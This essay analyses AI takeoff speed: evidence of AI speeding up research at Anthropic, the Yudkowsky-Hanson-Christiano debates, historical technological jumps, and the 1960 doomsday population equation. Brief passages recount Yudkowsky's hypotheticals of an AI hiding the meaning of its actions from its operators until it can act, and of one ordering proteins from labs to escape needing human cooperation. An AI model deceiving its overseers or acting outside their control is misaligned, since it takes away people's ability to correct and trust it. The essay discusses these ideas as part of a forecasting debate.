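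Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This agreement gives Cotra's calculation some support, but the doubts about staff surveys apply here too. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain is a threefold increase, which would take about eight ECI points at the threshold rate of 15 per cent a point. If Anthropic's newer models gained fewer points than that between the two reports, and if both reports accurately measure total research productivity, the loop has recently become self-sustaining. Both conditions are doubtful, and the second is probably false, because people's work is only one input to research.

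Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to METR's figure of 80 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could have grown faster too. When AI helps researchers come up with more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

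AI would have to multiply labour by 7.4 to triple the pace through labour alone. If research compute tripled as well, AI would only have to triple labour. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this growth in compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Some of that extra compute might still count as an effect of AI, since more productive researchers gave the company more reason to buy it. But a speed-up that depends on buying more chips is not a software intelligence explosion, and it could end when money or electricity runs short. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens the case for a self-sustaining loop more than the case for a real speed-up.

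### Where is the explosion?

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam published an essay in the newsletter *Noahpinion* titled "Where's the intelligence explosion?" The question is fair. The best outside estimate is that AI has doubled the speed of progress, and some ways of analysing the same data show almost no speedup, though one might expect a much larger effect if AI writes four-fifths of a leading company's code.

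The public record also allows a less dramatic reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no other change in the trend. A single jump could come from an unusually large training run, and it would not recur unless the runs kept growing. The wider economy has not changed much either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

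A loop could sustain itself briefly and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief periods of acceleration "growth spurts". They think spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of research than others, particularly those where it can easily check its own results.

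The best reply to the single-jump reading is Mowshowitz's argument that the acceleration no longer looks like one step once the graph includes models that Anthropic has used internally. Estimates from the same index have risen from about 1.7 to about 1.9 as newer models were added. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also getting better quickly at tasks relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The economy could lag far behind, because AI may improve first at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code. Progress on these tasks is enough to speed up AI research without changing how most firms work.

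We should also expect a modest speed-up while people still do much of the research. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory where AI can do half the tasks could never do more than about six times as much research as its people alone, even with unlimited compute. Cotra's calculation explains why most of a gain in researchers' productivity does not show up in the models' scores. So the lack of an explosion in 2026 is only weak evidence that there won't be one later.

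This reply can be tested. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling rises from six times the human level to about 370 times when AI goes from doing half of all research tasks to doing nine-tenths. If the pace of progress hardly changed during that shift, the human-only tasks could no longer explain it, and a shortage of compute would become a much more likely explanation.

Companies could test for such a shortage now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose a cheaper version in which AI systems supply the labour. The cheapest test would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

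## Sudden or gradual takeoff

Even if AI progress becomes self-sustaining, the takeoff could be sudden or gradual. Takeoffs can vary in speed, smoothness, and concentration. Concentration is how much of the progress comes from one project rather than from many companies or the whole economy.

If a laboratory kept a steady stream of improvements to itself and overtook the rest of the world within a year, the takeoff would be fast, smooth and concentrated. If it instead published one discovery that put the whole industry five years ahead of the trend overnight, progress would jump but nobody would gain a lead. Much of the older debate did not separate these properties, because Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, expected it to be fast, discontinuous and local to one project.

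### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, drew part of his evidence from human evolution. He pointed out that natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence took exponentially more work than the last, the later step should have been far slower. He called this version of the comparison incredibly oversimplified. The comparison is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but returns could be steady without producing a jump.

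The comparison with chimpanzees is more relevant to a sudden jump. Yudkowsky later argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. A small change in brain design seems to have greatly increased what humans could do.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. He argued that the trait evolution selects for changes continuously, while other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, adding a few genes to something like a chimpanzee gave humans abilities in many fields that none of their ancestors had faced, such as nuclear engineering. He concluded that designs with this property exist and that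 AI researchers could come across one.

Human evolution shows that a small change can bring very general abilities, but it doesn't show that AI development will go through such a change. Companies now test each model on a wide range of useful tasks, which makes an unnoticed gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans less likely, though abilities that nobody tests for could still appear suddenly.

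### A reactor that doubled every two minutes

Yudkowsky illustrated the role of feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction keeps growing only if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1.

Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, gave a *k* of 0.9946. If they alone had given 1.0006, about 0.6 per cent more, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. Fermi avoided this because he understood the physics, and he could not have foreseen the danger from earlier readings of the neutron level alone.

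Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. He used it to describe three possible outcomes of reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. If ability rises only with the logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work might give an ability of 3. Adding those 3 units to the work raises ability to 3.0013, and the next round adds almost nothing.
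- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI systems join a world economy of billions of people, none contributes more than a tiny part of the progress, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for prompt returns. An AI system quickly turns its gains into better algorithms or more computing power, without waiting for new chip factories.

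He expected the explosion because an AI system could improve its own intelligence in ways people never could. Farming, science and computers all helped people invent more things, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than people have, but it does not show that *k* is well above 1. Even in a reactor far above the threshold, the reaction grows continuously. However, the difference between a jump and a doubling every tenth of a second hardly matters to an observer who checks once an hour.

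### One insight or thousands?

Hanson thought people had already tried something like this loop. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

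The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

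Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AI systems would build up a larger advantage than human teams with good tools. Engelbart's case seems a weak precedent for full automation, because his tools helped with writing and sharing documents while people did all the thinking. His case is a better guide to the present, when people still do much of the research.

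In the debate, Hanson expected the leading competitor to have a bigger lead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. He expected a smaller lead if competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. AI today has some features that would widen the lead and some that would narrow it. Companies share suppliers and hire each other's staff, but Anthropic removed findings from METR's assessment because they might speed up other developers. Such secrecy makes the widely shared takeoff that Hanson expected less likely.

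A sudden jump also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that people's ordinary work on AI may produce large leaps before AI begins to improve itself recursively. If he is right, takeoff could be discontinuous without an intelligence explosion.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the disagreement into one formula:

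rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

A system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Beyond a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so its own gains increase optimisation power. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential, and if recalcitrance rises quickly enough, progress slows down.

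Bostrom gave reasons why resistance might be low at the critical stage. If an otherwise complete system lacked only one insight, finding it could take AI from below human level to far above it. There might also be a "hardware overhang", a large stock of computers on which a newly successful program could run immediately. Either would speed up progress abruptly, since a hundredfold fall in resistance makes progress a hundred times faster while the fall lasts.

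The formula organises the argument but provides no evidence about the size of either quantity. Researchers estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, to supply some of that evidence. There is less room for a hardware overhang now than when Bostrom wrote, because the leading companies already run their models on as many chips as they can get. AI Impacts reviewed reasons why human-level AI might differ from other technologies and arrive in a jump, and found the arguments uncompelling, though not decisively so.

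### More's surge

Other critics accepted that machines might become very intelligent but doubted that the world would change as quickly. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange about Vinge, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would often have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. In More's view, the effects of superintelligence would be continuous even if it appeared discontinuously.

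Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario is partly an answer to this objection. In it, an AI system works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Some of these laboratories promised delivery in 72 hours, so the system would need very little cooperation. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 became good enough at predicting protein structures to be useful to biologists, but molecular factories did not follow. A superintelligence might find the remaining steps easy, but the example shows that solving the scientific problem does not by itself remove the practical delays.

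Max More said that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought a few would make little difference but expected faster change if they became widespread. Companies can copy software, so superintelligences could become widespread, and his doubts therefore apply mainly to work in the physical world. AI research could speed up long before factories and hospitals did.

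### A slightly worse system comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a more general argument for a gradual takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That system would already transform the economy and military power almost as much as the more intelligent one would, so the world should be changing very quickly by the time superintelligence arrives.

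Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The table applies this test to two invented growth paths, both starting from an output of 100.

| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
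| 3 | 9% | 118 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 15% | 136 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 169 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 40% | 237 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 65% | 391 | 3% | 123 |
| 8 | 100% | 783 | 100% | 246 |

On path A, output more than doubles in the four years from the end of year 2 to the end of year 6, from 108 to 237, and first doubles within a single year in year 8, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, output rises by less than 13 per cent in any four years before it doubles in year 8, so the takeoff is fast. At the end of year 7, the "slow" economy is more than three times as large as the "fast" one. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is thus compatible with an intelligence explosion, which he considers very likely.

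Path A is also not slow by other standards, since it goes from ordinary growth to a doubling in seven years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

AI output can grow exponentially, without any jump, and the takeoff can still be fast by Christiano's definition. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives an example in which AI output simply adds to human output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total rose from about 101 to 200, so a little human growth would complete the four-year doubling that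 a slow takeoff requires. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 150 to 300. Total output grew by only about 50 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Yudkowsky objected both to the argument and to the use of world output as a measure. He argued that a system with 19 of 20 crucial insights need not have 95 per cent of the effect of a system with all 20. For example, an AI system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait, but one that can hide all of it may act. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker systems from showing up in economic statistics. He thought it most likely that output would grow at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone.

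The objection to world output is persuasive, since people could lose control of AI before most firms had worked out how to use it. The argument about missing insights is weaker. Some last steps do make an enormous difference, but Yudkowsky would need evidence that AI has such a step ahead of it, while Christiano can point to how most technologies develop. Christiano was not very confident. He originally gave a fast takeoff a 30 per cent probability, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports about one in three, and the comment gives 40 to 50 per cent.

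AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever failed the test. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without first doubling over four thousand years, and a less certain one around the beginning of farming. It found no later cases. But estimates of output that far back are sparse, so the two cases are weak evidence that fast takeoffs have happened.

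### Ten jumps in the history of technology

Technologies have left better records than ancient economies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 21 cases that might involve a discontinuity and studied 38 trends connected with them. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

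The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. They found 39 large discontinuities, but only 14 were also robust. Ten events caused those 14. The table shows seven of these events, with details from Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) and the group's main report.

| Event | Measure | Change | Years of earlier progress |
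|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 13 m to 62.5 m | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | ship to cable | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 1 mile to 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about four times a liner's | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 2 to 4,500 times TNT | about 7,000 |
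| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | aircraft to rocket | about 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | about 30 K to over 90 K | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. However, they followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed some jumps.

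*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, tries to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had gone through a big discontinuity, and guessed that about a third of those, or 8 per cent of the total, would count as large and robust under closer study. But he relied on quick reading and his own judgement. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found discontinuities in only three, while he rated seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities.

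The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

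Several of the jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were far faster than ships. Missiles had a similar threshold, because an unpowered projectile has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace notes that someone watching the trend in rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump in delivery speed. A discontinuity in one measure can therefore be predicted from another.

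The jumps were more common in features such as the size of a ship than in how well a technology did its main job. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, since people presumably work hardest on overall performance. Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

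### A steeper slope is not a jump

AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network that helped start modern AI, won a major contest in 2012. But ten years is a high threshold in such a fast field. If software efficiency triples every year, a ten-year jump is about a 59,000-fold improvement, and even a three-year jump is 27-fold. The lack of ten-year jumps in past AI does not rule out smaller ones that would matter a great deal.

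More recent data show AI progress speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

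This is a change of slope. If an index that had risen by 10 points a year started to rise by 19, after a year it would be 9 points above the old trend, or about eleven months ahead. The index would take more than eleven years to get ten years ahead, whereas a ten-year jump would add 100 points at once. A forecaster who noticed the new slope could start using it within a year or two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that the speed-up may not be as large on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the benchmarks behind both measures depend heavily on what the models of the time can do. If so, the measures may agree because they share this fault rather than because they independently confirm the speed-up.

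The slope changed again in late 2025, this time at Anthropic. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration had occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until more than a year later, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and the leading edge of the field is not improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

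If that is right, AI doing research contributed less to the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic than METR believes. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, but it acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a new training method should raise the slope once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it.

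A single result far above the trend, such as the one some readers see in Anthropic's Mythos, is harder to classify. It could be the start of faster progress or a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. We can tell which only from the results of later models.

### Three explosions with different delays

Delays in the feedback loop limit how suddenly a takeoff could happen. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a loop in which AI improves software, one in which it designs better chips, and one in which AI and robots produce more chips. They expect AI to automate this work in that order, because software is entirely virtual and AI companies can see all of their own workflows, while chip production needs advanced robots.

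| Type of explosion | What AI has to improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software alone | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

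The percentages are the three researchers' judgements about what would happen once AI had automated the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war. The chance increases with each row of the table because each type adds another loop to the ones above it.

They also estimate how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. Software could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software, by about 13 factors of ten. Chip technology could add about six more and chip production about five. Recently, an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so software alone might allow about four such improvements. These estimates are rough because nobody has built anything close to the limits.

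Yudkowsky's reactor analogy helps explain why the type matters. Software improvements are like prompt neutrons, and new factories are like delayed ones. If the returns from software alone are high enough, a company could go through twelve three-month rounds of improvement in the three years it takes to build a factory. If the loop also needs new factories, growth can still continue without levelling off, but construction slows it, and outsiders would see the building sites.

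Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most concentrated in a software explosion and least concentrated in a full-stack one. They expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to give most power to whoever owns the AI chips and algorithms. An AI-technology explosion would probably also involve countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power across a wider industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states. Hanson's picture of many firms that need each other's products fits the full-stack case best, and Yudkowsky's single project fits the software case.

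### Smooth curves that defeat forecasters

Gradual change is not necessarily easier to forecast than abrupt change. For example, at the end of year 4 in the earlier table, a finance ministry might forecast output four years ahead by assuming that growth will continue at its latest rate. On the gradual path A, it would forecast 237, but the true figure is 783, more than three times as high. On the abrupt path B, it would forecast 127, and the true figure is 246, less than twice as high.

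The result reverses if the ministry revises its forecast every year. Its forecast for year 8, made at the end of year 7, is then about 17 per cent too low on path A and 49 per cent too low on path B. Forecasters who update often do better when change is gradual. Those who can't update, because they are planning power stations or pensions decades ahead, may do worse in a smooth takeoff than after a single jump. A better model would help them too, since the growth rates on path A rise in a regular pattern.

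Sudden jumps often leave most models intact. The Paris Gun sent shells about 25 times as high as the previous record, but physicists did not have to change their theory of projectiles, and the gun was not a great military success. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Forecasts of delivery times for short messages were therefore wrong by a huge factor, but forecasts for long documents remained correct. Similarly, a sudden leap in AI's ability to prove theorems could make forecasts about mathematics useless but leave forecasts of house prices almost unchanged.

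A jump can still be followed by faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, such as the Egyptian pyramids. They reached 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who sees a jump in AI should therefore consider both a steeper trend and a return to the old one.

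Whether a change looks sudden also depends on who is watching. In a comment on Sempere's essay, one critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. European shipbuilders had seen each improvement, but the Aztecs met the results all at once. Companies that use their best models internally for months before releasing them put the public in a similar position. Employees can revise their expectations with each new model, while everyone else has to forecast from older ones.

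## Population and output over the long run

World population and output provide a longer record of accelerating growth than almost any single technology does. In November 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois published an equation that predicted an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so the whole forecast can be checked, whereas growth equations for AI reach infinity on dates that are still in the future.

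### An equation for people who cooperate

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The resulting S-shaped curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. If they cooperate closely enough, a whole population resembles one player in a game against nature, and each extra person may make the others safer and better fed. The growth rate should then rise with population, *N*:

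(1/N) × dN/dt = a × N^(1/k),

where *a* and *k* are constants. The solution is

N = K / τ^k,

where *K* is another constant and τ (tau) is the number of years left until a date t₀, when *N* becomes infinite.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years,
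- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion,
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009.

The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because *k* is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. (The published doubling time is 0.445τ, apparently a slip, since the equation gives 0.504τ.)

The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November, but an uncertainty of 5.5 years is too large to single out a day. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues the same. Still, the extrapolation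 was serious, and von Foerster and colleagues had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

In the middle of 1960 there were 66.37 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.81 billion. The table repeats this calculation for later years. The recorded figures for 1960, 1974 and 1987 come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the last two are rounded United Nations estimates.

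| Year | Equation, billions | Recorded, billions | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 6% too low |
| 1974 | 3.56 | 4.0 | 11% too low |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.2 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

Demographers disliked the forecast, and Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) repeats the public health expert Harold Dorn's 1962 prediction that it would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable. Dorn was wrong, since for three decades the equation's main fault was underestimating the population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The population figures for 1974 and 1987 were higher than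 the equation predicted, which supports Umpleby's title.

Accounts differ on when the equation failed. *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern, says population began to fall behind the equation's predictions in about 1993, halfway to the predicted date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of them in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence in the late 1970s.

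The earlier date makes sense if one looks at growth rates instead of totals. Between 1960 and 1974, the recorded population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent under the equation. Between 1974 and 1987, it grew by 1.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent under the equation. So the growth rate had been falling for years when Umpleby found population ahead of schedule, and the total was still ahead only because of its earlier lead.

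Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. On November 13, 2026, there were a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about low birth rates.

### What broke the curve

The 1960 equation holds only if more people produce more technology and output, and more output leads to more people. The second condition held for most of history because extra food kept more children alive. It stopped holding when people chose to have fewer children as they got richer, so output could keep growing without a matching rise in population.

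For a while, falling death rates hid the change. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies were saving lives in many countries where birth rates were still high, so population grew even faster than the equation implied. But death rates can fall only so far. According to Bradshaw (2026), the tendency of larger populations to grow faster had already broken down in the 1950s, and from 1962 the growth rate fell as population rose. The equation was therefore failing at about the time it was published.

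Von Foerster and colleagues discussed a control mechanism for population, which they called a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They thought setting one up would be extraordinarily difficult. Cohen was therefore a little unfair in telling Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance, so von Foerster's group had identified the right variable and the right size of change but underestimated how likely it was. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but much of the fall came from couples' own decisions.

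The demographers' most obvious objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but it was little help in predicting when the equation would fail, because the equation didn't imply such a short doubling time until the middle of 2025. A more realistic ceiling is growth of 4 per cent a year, roughly what Kenya reached around 1980, and the equation's growth rate passed that in 2002. Actual growth stopped accelerating some forty years earlier. Physical limits ruled out an infinite population, but they couldn't be used to work out when the curve would fail. The same may be true of AI, where people often argue about limits that are still many factors of ten away.

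Population could still be forecast despite the broken link. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, using separate assumptions about births and deaths. The error was about 2 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the equation. Luck probably helped, since the high and low versions of the projection ran from 4.9 to 6.9 billion. But because the projection tracked births separately, it could represent a fall in births, which the equation's single curve could not.

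The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, calls the episode a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". The equation had fit the data closely for nearly two thousand years, but it failed once one of the relationships it assumed stopped holding. Because the failed forecast was of a singularity, the episode is a reason to distrust other forecasts of this type, but it doesn't support the claim that the world becomes unforecastable after a singularity.

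### A new date, and a curve that bends away

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. On a graph of 1/*N* against time, a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero at the date when *N* would become infinite. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the original date.

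Before 1700, however, the data follow a much slower curve. Population took about three thousand years to triple at first, then its growth gradually sped up. Had it stayed on that curve, population would be about 0.8 billion today and would become infinite in the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of that revolution to about 1700, though the method assumes that history had exactly six "hard steps".

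In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, given their equation and the evidence of her time. With Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve, she would have missed by eleven centuries. This undermines the 1960 claim, because the date looks stable only to someone who already knows which equation to use.

Since 2000 the points have bent away from the straight line. Yakovenko calls this an "avoided crossing", a term from quantum physics for two curves that approach each other and then turn aside. Near the critical date, the new formula is

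N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²),

where *t* is the year. Long before 2030 the 32 hardly matters, and the formula gives the old hyperbola. In 2030 the population peaks at 263/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then declines. The fastest growth in this formula has a timescale of 64 years, and Yakovenko suggests that population growth can't speed up further once its timescale is as short as a human life.

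The formula describes the bend without deriving it from births and deaths, and its forecast already looks doubtful. The recorded population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and was rising by about 70 million a year. At that pace it would reach about 8.27 billion in 2026, above the predicted peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, while a curve that Bradshaw fitted to the years of slowing growth gives 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Curves that are similar for past years can therefore produce forecasts that differ by decades and billions of people.

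### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Let output be

Y = A × N^α,

where *A* is the level of technology and α (alpha) is below 1 because land is limited, so each extra person adds less than the last. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. Output per person, A × N^(α−1), therefore stays constant, and *N* rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is ½, for example, doubling the level of technology supports four times as many people.

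Kremer then assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use the invention. Technology then grows at a rate *gN*, where *g* is a constant, and population grows at the rate

(1/N) × dN/dt = g × N / (1 − α).

This is the 1960 equation with *k* = 1. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. He also let population growth fall at high incomes, so the full model doesn't require an infinite population.

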